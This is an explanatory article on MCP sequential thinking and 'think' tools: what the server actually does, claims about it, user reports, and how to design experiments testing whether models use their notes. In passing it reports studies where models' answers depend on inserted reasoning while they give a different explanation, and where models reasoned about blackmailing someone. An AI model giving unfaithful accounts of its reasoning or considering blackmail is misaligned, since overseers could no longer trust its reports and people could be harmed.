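# Sequential thinking tools and whether language models use the notes they write

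## What is a sequential thinking tool, and what does it do?

A sequential thinking tool is a small program that gives a language model a place to write numbered thoughts while it works on a problem. A language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, based on all the text before it. The tool returns only a few counters. It doesn't reason, calculate anything from the thoughts or look anything up. Many developers nonetheless recommend it to improve models' reasoning, while some users report that models never return to the notes they write.

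Both groups could be right, because they are talking about different things. Whether a model succeeds more often with the tool is a separate question from whether it looks back at its notes or whether their content affects its answer. Writing notes might help a model even if it never visibly consults them. A model might also cite its notes at every step and give the answer it would have given anyway. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing that the software does very little with a thought.

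### How a model calls a tool

A language model on its own can only produce text. To let it search the web or edit a file, developers run it in a loop with other software. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The application that runs the loop first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and some fields to fill in. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each field. In an example from Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates*, the tool's name is "search" and its one field holds the word "otters". The application detects the request, pauses the model and runs the matching software. It then adds the result after the request and restarts the model on the full text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without making another request.

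The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next word. It holds the user's question, the tool descriptions, every result that has come back, and every request the model has written. The model ordinarily has no other memory of the task from one round of the loop to the next. A fact from earlier in the task is available to the model if it is still in the context, whether a tool or the model put it there.

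The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. According to the project's anniversary post in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026), it has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation. To offer a tool, a developer writes a small program called a "server". Any application that follows the standard can then show the server's tools to a model and pass the model's requests to the server.

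### The official server, field by field

The best-known sequential thinking tool is one of these servers. The Model Context Protocol project keeps it in a public repository, modelcontextprotocol/servers, as one of seven reference servers. The maintainers describe all seven as educational examples for developers and warn that they are not production-ready. This one is still widely used, with about 410,000 downloads in a month according to Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-sequential-thinking*, a package record from spring 2026.

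That record gives 2025.12.18 as the latest version. Daily News' *Model Context Protocol Servers Repository Releases Version 2026.8.31* lists sequential thinking among the packages updated in the newer August release, which it describes as routine, with no major new features. There may well be a later version by now, since the directory Enterprise DNA counted eight releases of the repository in 90 days. Two public copies of the code, both older than the August release, show in detail how the server works. One is a copy of the main file on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. The other, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, is an earlier version with the whole program in a single file.

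The server offers one tool, with the name "sequentialthinking". A request to it has four required fields and five optional ones.

| Field | What the model puts in it | What the server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| thought | The text of the current step | Stores it and prints it to a log |
| thoughtNumber | The position of this thought in the sequence | Stores it and returns it |
| totalThoughts | An estimate of how many thoughts the problem needs | Stores it and returns it, after raising it if thoughtNumber is higher |
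| nextThoughtNeeded | True if another thought should follow, otherwise false | Stores it and returns it |
| isRevision (optional) | True if this thought revises an earlier one | Stores it and changes the label in the log |
| revisesThought (optional) | The number of the earlier thought | Stores it and prints it in the log |
| branchFromThought (optional) | The number of the thought where an alternative line begins | Stores it and prints it in the log |
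| branchId (optional) | A name for the alternative line | Stores it, groups the branch's thoughts under that name and returns the list of names |
| needsMoreThoughts (optional) | True if the planned end came too early | Stores it |

In the Hugging Face copy, the function that handles a request has five steps. It first checks that the four required fields are present and of the right type. It raises totalThoughts if the model has passed its own estimate. It then appends the thought to a list in the program's memory and, if the request marks a branch, to a second list for that branch. Next, it draws a box around the text and prints it to a log for the person running the server. *Sequential Thinking MCP Server*, the server's README, explains that users can switch this logging off. Finally, the function returns five values: the thought's number, the total, whether another thought should follow,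 the names of any branches, and the length of the history.

None of the five outputs contains the text of a thought. The program uses its stored list only to count the entries. The later copy on Glama moves the function into a separate file but declares the same five outputs.

The server also doesn't check whether a thought's content matches its label. A model can label its seventh thought a revision of its third and then write something unrelated, and the server will accept it. In the older copy, a model can mark a thought as a revision without giving the number of the thought it revises. An open proposal on GitHub includes tests that would make this omission an error, as well as a branch without a name, but these checks don't cover the thought's content. A revision doesn't replace the original thought, so both stay in the list.

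The server also has a long description, which may matter more than the code. It runs to several dozen lines, all of which go into the model's context along with the tool. Under "Key features" it lists that the tool "Generates a solution hypothesis", verifies the hypothesis and "Provides a correct answer". The code does none of this, so those lines make sense only as a statement of what the model should do. Eleven numbered instructions follow, such as to start with an estimate, question earlier thoughts, express uncertainty, and set nextThoughtNeeded to false only when the answer is satisfactory. A modified version on Glama stores and counts thoughts in essentially the same way, but its rewritten description calls for at least 50 thoughts on complex problems and 100 or more for deep research. A model would probably behave quite differently with this version than with the official server, and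 nearly all of the difference would come from the prompt.

### The think tool

Anthropic has described an even simpler design for its Claude models, the "think" tool. It has a single text field, "thought", and calling it triggers no other action. The model writes in the field, and the text stays in the conversation. The tool has no numbers, branches or estimates, and no server keeps a history of the thoughts.

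Anthropic presented the think tool as a way for a model to pause in the middle of a task. For example, a customer service agent may have to look up a booking before it can tell which airline rules apply. With the tool, the model can stop after the result arrives and write out whether it has what it needs to continue. Anthropic contrasted this with "extended thinking", in which Claude reasons at length before it starts responding. It described reasoning in the think tool as less comprehensive and more focused on newly discovered information. The company reported better benchmark scores with the tool, but also longer prompts and more output.

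The sequential thinking server has four compulsory fields, so a model that records a thought must also state how far along it is and whether it has finished. The server then returns those statements, so a model that has just written "true" under nextThoughtNeeded gets the same "true" back. This may cue the model to continue, but it adds no new information.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for the total price of 12 notebooks at £4 each, with 25% off the goods for orders over £40 and a £5 delivery charge. The model makes three calls to the sequential thinking server and uses the last one to correct a mistake.

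| Call | What the model writes | What the server returns | What the context holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "12 × £4 = £48. That is over £40, so the discount applies." Thought 1 of 2, another needed | Number 1, total 2, another needed, no branches, history length 1 | The tool description, the question, thought 1 and its counters |
| 2 | "Add delivery: £53. Take off 25%: £39.75." Thought 2 of 2, another needed | Number 2, total 2, another needed, no branches, history length 2 | All of the above, plus thought 2 and its counters |
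| 3 | "The discount covers goods only. £48 less 25% is £36, plus £5 is £41." Thought 3 of 2, revises thought 2, none needed | Number 3, total 3, none needed, no branches, history length 3 | All of the above, plus thought 3 and its counters |

The model now writes its answer, £41. The server changed only one number, turning "3 of 2" into "3 of 3". The figure £41 appears once in the context, in the third request, which the model wrote itself. The wrong figure, £39.75, is also still there because neither the server nor the application removed it, so the model has to use the later thought and disregard the earlier one.

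At the third call, the model needed the £48 from the first. That figure was a few lines up in the context, and the model did not have to fetch it, because a mechanism called attention lets a language model draw on any earlier part of the context when it produces a word.

The server never returns the thoughts, and normally it doesn't need to, because they stay in the context as the model's own earlier words and the model can use them without retrieving them. The official server has no tool for fetching an old thought, so a log of its tool calls will never show a model doing so. The absence of such calls isn't evidence that the model ignored what it wrote.

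A recent change to MCP helps to show how little the stored copy matters. The protocol's July 2026 version has what Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls a "stateless core", and as Releasebot reprints the project's explanation, any request can now go to any running copy of a server. If someone hosted the sequential thinking server as several copies behind one address, each copy would presumably count only the thoughts that happened to reach it, and the history length would come out wrong. The model would still have every thought in front of it. (The usual installation runs a single copy on the user's own machine, so the problem does not arise there.)

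A model's context has a limited length, so some applications delete or summarize older tool calls to make room. The model can then no longer read the original thoughts in those calls. The official server keeps them in memory until the program stops, but provides no way to retrieve them.

Some variants let a model retrieve the notes it wrote, which it would have to do in some situations. *Sequential Thinking Tools* documents a server with an additional tool, get_thinking_history, which returns up to 50 stored thoughts by default and 500 at most. Another variant, described in Claude Marketplaces' *MCP Sequential Thinking*, keeps working notes in a database on the user's machine, where they survive a restart. Neither project claims that its software thinks. The first includes a prompt that presents the server "as a scratchpad and validator, not as an external reasoning engine", and the second's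 README states that it "does not generate, judge or improve reasoning".

### How a tool that does nothing could still matter

The tool might improve results in at least four ways, some of which don't require the model to use the content of its notes.

One way the tool could help is by making the model generate more words before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, in a fixed number of steps. If it has to answer at once, all its work on the problem must fit into those steps. Writing a paragraph first gives it many more steps and lets each new word build on the earlier ones. This computation happens while the model writes the request, so it is over by the time the server receives the thought. In principle, some of the benefit could remain even if the words were unrelated to the problem.

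The notes may also put intermediate results, like the £48 in the example, where later steps can attend to them. This use depends on the notes' content. If someone changed the £48 in the first thought to £84 and let the model continue, a model that relied on the note would get a wrong total, but one that redid the multiplication without writing it out would not.

The tool also acts as a prompt. Its description includes instructions to plan, doubt and verify, and at every step the model fills in fields about whether the work is finished. A model might check its answer because of these instructions rather than because of the notes it wrote. If this were the main mechanism, the same instructions in an ordinary prompt should work about as well, without a server. For agents, the timing could also matter, since calling the tool gives them a chance to stop and consider a result before acting on it.

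Finally, the notes are a record that people can read. Someone supervising an agent can follow them and step in when the plan looks wrong. This is useful even if the notes don't improve the answers, but how useful depends on whether they reflect what actually led to the answers.

These tools also have drawbacks. Each thought takes time and money to generate, and each call restarts the model on a longer context. A mistaken note also stays in that context, where it can mislead the model as easily as a correct one can help it.

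### Where the idea came from

Language models wrote out intermediate steps before sequential thinking tools existed. In *Show Your Work*, Maxwell Nye and colleagues (2021) trained models to write these steps in a "scratchpad" before giving a result. The tasks included adding long numbers, evaluating polynomials and predicting what short Python programs would do, and the models did considerably better when they could work line by line than when they had to produce the result directly. The scratchpad was part of the model's own output, which the model could then read as context.

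Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) found that large models could write out their reasoning without special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the models imitated the format. Google's largest model at the time went from about 18% correct to about 57% on a set of grade-school math problems. "Chain of thought" now means any reasoning that a model writes in words before it answers.

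Neither of these involved tools. *ReAct* (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2022) made the connection by having a model alternate between written thoughts and actions such as searching Wikipedia. Its formal description nearly defines the think tool. The description starts with the set A of actions an agent can perform, each of which affects the outside world and returns an observation, and adds the set L of everything that can be said in language. An action from L is a thought. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, and only adds to the context on which the model bases its next action. The think tool packages such a thought as a tool call, and the sequential thinking server adds numbering and an acknowledgment.

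Developers have since trained models to produce a chain of thought without a tool or a worked example to prompt it. Anthropic's version is called extended thinking. Anthropic has updated its account of the think tool, which it invented, to recommend extended thinking instead in most cases. It says extended thinking has improved since its release and provides similar benefits with better integration and performance.

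## Who recommends these tools, and what do users report?

Anthropic prefers extended thinking, but developers still install the sequential thinking server in large numbers and recommend it to one another. They offer very little evidence that it helps. Most recommendations include no test results, and the few available figures are either one person's estimates or comparisons between versions of the tool.

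### How popular is the server?

Ecosyste.ms counted 175,956 monthly downloads of the official package in mid-2025, and monthly downloads had more than doubled by spring 2026. MCP.so's *Most Popular Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* ranked the server first, with more than 5,550 uses by March 2025 on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. A year later, MCP.Directory's *Top 10 Most Popular MCP Servers in 2026* placed it third among 1,864 servers, with about 5,500 views and 569 installs through that site.

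These figures don't measure how many people use the server. One person can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages too. *Sequential Thinking in Claude Code*, a guide by a developer named Bhave, says some users install the server and then forget about it. The guide calls it both one of the most recommended servers and one of the most misused.

Some larger published figures don't describe this server. MCP.Directory's *MCP Server Leaderboard* ranks servers by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and lists Sequential Thinking with 80,527. Two other servers, Memory and Filesystem, have the same number because the stars belong to the repository that all three share. The package record at Ecosyste.ms shows about five million Docker downloads, but those are downloads of a larger software bundle that contains the package.

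### What do the recommendations claim?

A typical claim comes from *Upgrade Any LLM with Sequential Thinking MCP*, a post on the community forum of the AI company SambaNova. Its author connected the server to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and reported "Fewer hallucinations" and "Better reasoning". The post doesn't name a task, give any numbers or compare the results with the same model's answers without the server. This model has no built-in reasoning, so a tool that made it work in steps might well have helped. But an ordinary instruction to work in steps might have helped just as much, and the author doesn't report trying one.

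MCP.Directory claims that the server improves accuracy on multi-step problems and cites the number of installs as evidence. About one view in ten led to an install, compared with roughly one in sixteen for the most popular server on its list. The site concludes that developers keep the server "because it genuinely improves AI reasoning quality", but an install count can't show whether anyone kept it or why.

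The directory Enterprise DNA lists a "measurable lift on multi-step tasks" among the server's advantages but gives no measurement. It also warns that nobody there has checked the listing, and the listing's installation command installs a different program, the Memory server.

The official server returns only counters and branch names, as its source code on Glama shows. But another directory, ContextBolt, says in *Sequential Thinking* that the server stores the thoughts and "surfaces it back to Claude on demand". This wrongly suggests that the server gives the model a memory it would otherwise lack, though the same page correctly explains that the log of thoughts is in the conversation.

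*Enhancing Claude with In-conversation reasoning* (2025), a guide by the web agency QED42, calls the server "an advanced reasoning tool" and describes settings for choosing a pattern of thought and limiting the number of steps. The official README mentions neither setting. The guide also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on them. According to the agency, when the guide was published in April 2025, users who wanted Claude's reasoning mode in the middle of a conversation had to open a new chat and have a paid account. The server worked in the existing chat and didn't require a paid account. This was a good reason to try it, even if its reasoning was no better than that of the built-in mode.

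Some of the stronger claims may come from the tool's own description, which is easy to mistake for a list of features. Lasn reprints it in full in *Anthropic's Sequential Thinking MCP*. He or she recommends the server for architectural decisions and complex debugging, and illustrates its effect with an outline of how an AI would refactor a system, not a recorded session. MCP.Directory's *Sequential Thinking* advertises a "step by step math solver", although the server can't do any mathematics. gentic.news' *Sequential Thinking MCP*, which its publisher labels as AI-generated, gives a post on the developer site dev.to as its source. Repeating claims from other sources can make a recommendation look better supported than it is.

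Verdent, which sells its own coding tool, makes more modest claims about the server than some others do. It describes the server as a framework for "organizing and presenting reasoning processes" and says it doesn't replace Claude's capabilities.

### What do users report?

Bhave gives the most detailed first-hand account, a favorable one based on nine months of using the server in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bhave values the server because it lets people inspect the reasoning and gives the model a recognized way to take back a wrong assumption, but doesn't think it makes Claude smarter. Bhave finds these two features particularly useful with Opus 4.7, a Claude model that decides how much to reason and doesn't show the user the result.

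The main example is a website build that worked on Bhave's own machine but failed about 30% of the time on the server that tests new code. Without the tool, Claude blamed a stale cache. When Bhave asked for sequential thinking, Claude wrote that intermittent failures suggested a timing problem. In its third thought, which it marked as a revision of the second, Claude narrowed this down to a startup routine that might be running twice, which turned out to be the cause. Bhave estimates that the session took 12 minutes and would otherwise have taken an evening.

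Bhave tells the story twice, with one revised thought in one version and two in the other, and the wording of the first thought also differs, so the printed thoughts are probably a tidied version of the log. If Claude wrote them as printed, it returned to an earlier note. The comparison also changed more than the tool, because the prompt Bhave recommends for invoking it asks Claude to work step by step and revise earlier steps when the evidence goes against them. Claude might have found the bug with that instruction alone, or on a second attempt.

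Bhave also reviewed 1,200 sessions from three months. Claude called the tool in 38% of them, or about 456. Bhave judged the calls clearly important in "roughly 22%" of those sessions, "about 8% of all sessions", and unnecessary in "the other 16%". These figures are inconsistent. If the 22% is a share of the 456 sessions, the tool was important in about 100 and unnecessary in about 30% of all sessions, not 16%. If it is a share of all 1,200, the tool was important in about 264, which fits the 16% but not the 8%. Either way, the figures are one user's opinion of what Claude would have done without the tool, which Bhave didn't test by rerunning the sessions.

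The same caution applies to a chart in the guide, which shows gains of 62% for debugging and 48% for architecture decisions, almost no gain for simple refactoring and a 12% loss for documentation. Bhave calls these numbers directional estimates and says they draw partly on reports from two other developers. One of them, Rob Marshall, reported a "60–70% reduction on complex features" after a month of using Claude Code with the server, though it is unclear from the quotation what fell. The passage Bhave quotes from the other, Luis Gallardo, compares Claude Code with Cursor, a rival coding program, so it isn't evidence about sequential thinking.

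Bhave advises against using the tool at all for renaming, documentation and clearly specified edits. According to Bhave, a small edit that should take one tool call can take four to six with the tool, and five thoughts on Sonnet 4.6 add roughly three to six cents.

Bhave also quotes a comment from the forum Hacker News that the tool is "better than thinking mode [for certain use cases]", and praises the commenter for limiting the claim. But the limitation is in square brackets, which normally mark an editor's addition, so the commenter may have made a broader claim.

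Users are less enthusiastic in *How to Use Sequential Thinking*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The person who started it had seen the server in lists of the most popular tools but couldn't understand how it worked after studying the official documents. Another user hadn't "found it super useful", except for more systematic planning, and attributed the server's popularity partly to its place in the official repository, whose stars raise the server's ranking. That user preferred a different server that searches through several possible lines of reasoning. A third suggested having the model write its steps into a task file and carry them out one at a time. None of them gave a task, a model version or a log, so the thread is no better evidence about the tool than the favorable SambaNova post.

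The developer of one variant likes the tool while being clear that it does nothing. In Glama's *Sequential Thinking MCP*, the developer explains that this version only makes an agent log its thoughts and plans, "without actually doing anything, except prompting itself", and has found this sufficient for any kind of language model. The developer offers no test, but the explanation is at least consistent with the code. (The developer also presents this as a difference from the original server, which in fact does little more.)

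### Do models write thoughts and never return to them?

The complaint that models write thoughts and never return to them has even less evidence behind it than the praise does. None of the users above describes seeing this happen, and there seems to be no public first-hand report that names the model and the task and includes a transcript. For now, it is best to treat the complaint as hearsay, though it may be true.

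There are some indirect signs that people have run into the problem. A set of instructions for using the tool on skills.sh, a site for sharing agent instructions, tells the model to link corrections to earlier thoughts "rather than just appending unconnected thoughts". It also warns against placeholder thoughts that only announce more thinking. Its author may have seen models do these things or just anticipated them. Another developer advertises a modified server on MCP.so, *Sequential Thinking Claude Code*, as making better use of branching and revision, which suggests dissatisfaction with how models used these features before. The listing has no examples. The "100% test coverage" it mentions means that automated tests run all of the program's code, which doesn't show how well a model reasons with it.

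### How have developers changed the tool?

Some developers have given models a way to retrieve their earlier thoughts. The best-known example is Scott Spence's *mcp-sequentialthinking-tools*, the server with the get_thinking_history tool. Spence also claims less for the software than he used to. He promised "intelligent tool suggestions" with confidence scores in an earlier README for *Sequential Thinking Tools*, but says in the current one that the server doesn't choose tools for the model. The server does check the names of the tools the model recommends, but nothing else about the recommendations. If the model supplies a list of available tools and then recommends one that isn't on it, the server returns an error and doesn't store the thought.

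Spence doesn't report whether models ever call the history tool, which would be of little use in a short task. The text the tool returns may differ from what the model wrote, because the server removes passages that look like attempts to smuggle instructions into the conversation.

Other variants return more text or require more input. The *Structured Thinking MCP Server* on npm includes a tool that summarizes the whole record, but the server had only 33 downloads a week in July 2025, when the official package had about 40,000. The critical-thinking server on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in Go, requires a confidence level, assumptions, a critique and a counter-argument for every thought. It returns a text transcript as well as the counters. CloudWeGo offers a port for Eino, its framework for building agents, and claims that the port improves problem-solving.

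At least one variant, MCPSlim's *sequential-thinking-slim*, shortens the tool's description. MCPSlim puts the original at about 1,529 tokens (words or pieces of words) and says its version is 55% shorter with "full functionality". The code may work the same way, but the tool might lose half of its effect along with half of its description.

The code-reasoning server is a variant for programming tasks. Its developer compared four prompts on seven programming scenarios, and the server has used the winner since April 2025. Yarn's *Code Reasoning MCP Server* gives average solution scores of 86% for the winner, 84% for the original sequential thinking prompt, and 83% and 82% for the other two. The winner and the original compare as follows.

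| Scenario | Winning prompt | Original prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm selection | 87% | 82% | +5 |
| Bug identification | 87% | 92% | −5 |
| Multi-stage implementation | 83% | 82% | +1 |
| System design analysis | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Code debugging | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Compiler optimization | 83% | 73% | +10 |
| Cache strategy | 86% | 87% | −1 |

Without the compiler optimization scenario, the winning prompt and the original have the same average score. The README gives one score for each prompt and scenario and doesn't show how much scores vary when Claude repeats a task, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. The developer calls the improvement marginal and credits a line that tells the model to end each thought by asking what it is missing or needs to reconsider. That may be right, but the winning prompt also produced the most thoughts, and the comparison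 can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of writing more. All four prompts were for use with the tool, and Yarn lists no scores for Claude working without it, so the test can't show whether even the best prompt was better than no tool.

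## How can one tell whether a model uses its notes?

Running the same tasks without the tool would show whether the tool helps. It wouldn't settle whether the model uses its notes, because people can mean at least four things by that:

1. The model succeeds more often when it has the tool.
2. The model visibly returns to an earlier note by citing, revising or retrieving it (read-back).
3. The answer depends on what the notes say, so different notes would lead to different answers (content dependence).
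4. The model gains only from generating more text before it answers, and almost any text would do.

### How the four come apart

In the earlier example of the order of 12 notebooks, the correct total was £41. If the instructions in the tool's description are what help, the model will reach £41 more often even when its notes are blank.

A tool's description can change answers by itself, though not always for the better. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2% right with no tool, but 63.5% when they had a related but unneeded tool, such as one for looking up astronomical data. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in under 8% of trials, yet its score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. A think tool has a very different description, so there is no reason to expect the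 same fall.

A model can also write "as thought 1 showed, the goods cost £48" when it would have reached its final answer, £41, without thought 1. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found something similar with retrieved passages, using a test adapted from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). Their model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's sentence into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case the model still correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker, but now cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had nothing about him except the copied words. The model switched its citation to the altered passage for 3% to 15% of claims, depending on the set of questions.

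The reverse, using a note without mentioning it, is probably more common. A model that takes the £48 from its first thought and multiplies it by 0.75 has used the note, even if it never mentions thought 1. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that inserting sentences into a model's reasoning changed its answers, but the model often gave a different explanation when asked.

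Content dependence doesn't imply success either. If the model had trusted its mistaken second thought, it would have answered £39.75.

The fourth sense could explain the first, so the two usually occur together. But extra text could help a model while something else about the tool did equal harm, leaving the success rate unchanged.

### Notation

Call the question x, the notes z and the answer a. The effect of the tool is a difference in success rates:

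effect = P(a is correct | x, tool) − P(a is correct | x, no tool), averaged over the tasks.

If a model solves 200 of 400 tasks without the tool and 220 with it, the effect is 5 percentage points.

Content dependence is the change in the distribution of a, from P(a | x, z) to P(a | x, z′), when z′ replaces z and x stays the same. It compares distributions because models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one changed answer may be due to chance. Suppose a model with the correct £48 in its notes answers £41 in 90 runs out of 100. With £84 there instead, it answers £41 in only 30 runs and £68, the total that follows from the wrong figure, in 60, so 60 answers in 100 have changed. A shift from one wrong answer to another would also count, because correctness isn't part of the definition.

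The question can influence the answer directly or through the notes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) calls these the "direct effect" and the "indirect effect". If a model multiplies again instead of using the £84 in its notes, that is a direct effect.

When a model writes several notes, an experimenter who alters one must also decide whether to keep the later notes or have the model rewrite them. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning and reruns the agent from there, so the change can spread to later steps. Keeping the later notes fixed would measure only the altered note's direct effect.

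### An experiment with six arms

An experiment with six versions, called arms, would separate most of the possible reasons a tool helps. The simplest tasks to use are ones that end in a single short answer. The table uses invented numbers to show the success rates to expect if the tool raises success from 50% to 60% for just one reason. A real tool could work for several reasons at once.

| Arm | What the model has when it answers | If only the instructions matter | If only extra text matters | If only content matters |
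|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The question | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Optional tool | The question, the tool description and any notes it chose to write | 60% | 50–60% | 50–60% |
| Required tool | The question, the description and its notes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Deleted notes | The same, with every thought blank | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Filler | The same, with meaningless text of equal length in each thought | 60% | 60% | 50% |
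| Swapped notes | The same, with the notes from another task | 60% | 60% | 50% or less |

Most of this has precedents. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models with no tool, with a tool they always use, and with a tool they may use. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces a model's reasoning with a fixed passage from the model's own outputs and changes nothing else.

The last three arms should start from saved runs of the required-tool arm. The model writes its notes once, the experimenter makes the altered copies, and the model answers from each copy. Otherwise the arms would also differ in the quality of the original notes.

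**Comparing an optional tool with no tool** measures the effect of installing the tool and letting the model decide when to use it, which is what most users do. This comparison has to include every task, even those on which the model never called the tool. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), the image-reading agent DeepEyesV2 called a tool on some samples, and it answered 52.3% of those correctly both with and without tools, so counting successful calls would greatly overstate how much the tools helped. It is also possible to understate the benefit, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that longer reasoning went with more mistakes in one small model, but the link almost vanished when they compared attempts that followed the same plan. Bhave's review of 1,200 sessions has this problem,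 because Claude or Bhave chose when to use the tool.

Comparing a model's results when it must use the tool with its results when it has no tool shows the effect of writing notes on every task. If the model does worse when the tool is required than when it is optional, then with the optional tool it skipped notes on some tasks where they would have hurt.

Comparing **deleted notes with no tool** shows what the instructions do without the notes. Deletion removes the benefit of any computation the model did while writing the notes, because only the context carries that work forward to the answer. The software must also discard the internal results it stored for the deleted text. The comparison is less clean for an agent that edits files while it works, since a file can preserve a decision after the note behind it is gone.

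Comparing the filler condition with the deleted-notes condition measures the effect of length alone, and comparing the required-tool condition with the filler condition measures what the content adds. A model does about the same computation for each token it reads as for each token it writes, so the experimenter can supply the filler instead of having the model write it. The filler must match the notes in length, measured in tokens rather than words. Results vary with the kind of filler, so several kinds are worth trying. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found large gains from dots and counting on some problems, while Wang and Reid found almost none from padding short reasoning with irrelevant prose.

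**Required tool against swapped notes** tests whether the model's answer depends on the content of its notes, but the model may easily recognize and ignore notes about a different task. Changing a single figure, such as £48 to £84, better tests whether the model relies on that figure. The notes also shouldn't state the final answer, because the model could copy it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) removed the answer line from worked solutions, and the damage from corrupting the last third of the reasoning shrank from 76 points to 4 in one small model.

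No experimental arm measures whether the model goes back to its notes and uses them. To measure that, someone has to read the logs and count the citations of earlier notes and the genuine revisions, without relying on the tool's labels.

Every arm needs the same rules for the final answer. A model that can reason at length before answering may redo whatever the experimenter deleted. Without that reasoning, the model in the no-tool arm has nowhere to work through the problem, and the tool may look good only because it provides a place to write. A seventh arm, with the tool's instructions in an ordinary prompt and room to follow them, would show whether the tool itself is necessary.

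### Altered notes are unfamiliar

A model's own notes are rarely blank, full of dots or about a different problem, so replacing them with such text could lower its score even if it didn't use the original notes. The experimenter would then overestimate how much the original notes mattered.

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Bellam gave nine models tools for finding the code they needed to change. A placebo arm had tools that looked identical but returned random code from the same project. Most models did about as well with the placebo as with basic search alone, so the benefit came from the information the real tools returned. But one small model, Gemma 4 E2B, did 8 points better with the real tools than with basic search, and 4 points worse with the placebo. Comparing the real tools only with the placebo would have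 put their benefit at about 12 points. The gap between real and swapped notes likewise includes any harm from the swapped ones, so it is important to compare both with the no-tool arm.

Testing with unfamiliar text can also make notes seem less important than they are. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by people or taken from other contexts had little effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. The models often ignored or quickly overrode the unfamiliar sentences.

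One remedy is to have the model write several sets of notes for the same question and swap one set for another. All of them would be in its usual style, and some would contain different intermediate results. The experimenter should also rerun the model with its original notes to see how often the answer changes anyway. Khan and Bhuyan show why such a baseline matters. In one version of their test, the model cited a passage every time before they doctored it and 79% to 90% of the time afterward, a rate that would look damning without the baseline.

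### How many tasks are enough?

Even a well-designed experiment can give a misleading result if it has too few tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For two arms that both succeed at rate p on separate sets of n independent tasks, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% success with 400 tasks per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between arms is 1.96 × √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400), or about 7 points. With 50 tasks per arm, it is about 20 points, so a tool that appeared to raise success from 50% to 60% could have lowered it by 10 points or raised it by 30. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a real effect has to be larger than the margin. With 400 tasks per arm, it has to be about 10 points.

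The tasks must also be independent. Four hundred questions about 40 documents provide less information than 400 unrelated ones, because a model that misunderstands a document may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. The formula also fails when a model solves almost all or almost none of the tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives a margin of zero when a model solves every task, however few there are, and recommend other methods for small samples.

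Running both arms on the same tasks usually narrows the margin of error without adding runs, because neither arm can get more of the easy tasks. Only the tasks that one arm solves and the other fails then affect the comparison.

Suppose the no-tool arm solves 200 of 400 tasks. The tool arm solves 50 that the other failed and fails 30 that the other solved, for a total of 220, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the arms had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin of error would be 7 points and the gain could easily be chance. Because they attempted the same tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √((0.20 − 0.05²)/400), or about 4.4 points, where 0.20 is the share of tasks on which the arms differ and 0.05 is the gain. The tool therefore probably helps. Using the same tasks would not reduce the margin if success in one arm did not help predict success in the other, but that is unlikely when the same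 model attempts the same task.

Repeating each task also helps, because a model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score on a set of 500 programming tasks could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on those tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Repetition and pairing work best together. For 164 tasks at a 50% success rate, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points without repetition or pairing, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both. More runs can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

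Six arms allow fifteen pairwise comparisons, and at least one might look significant by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the important comparisons in advance and apply a stricter standard if there are several. Bellam did this for 27 tests. The largest Qwen3 model gained 2.6 points from the full set of tools (95% interval 0.7 to 4.5), but the gain narrowly missed the stricter standard.

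A small difference between two arms doesn't prove that they are equal. If real notes score 2 points higher than filler, with a margin of error of 7 points, the effect of their content might be anywhere from a 5-point loss to a 9-point gain.

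## Does a think tool raise the success rate?

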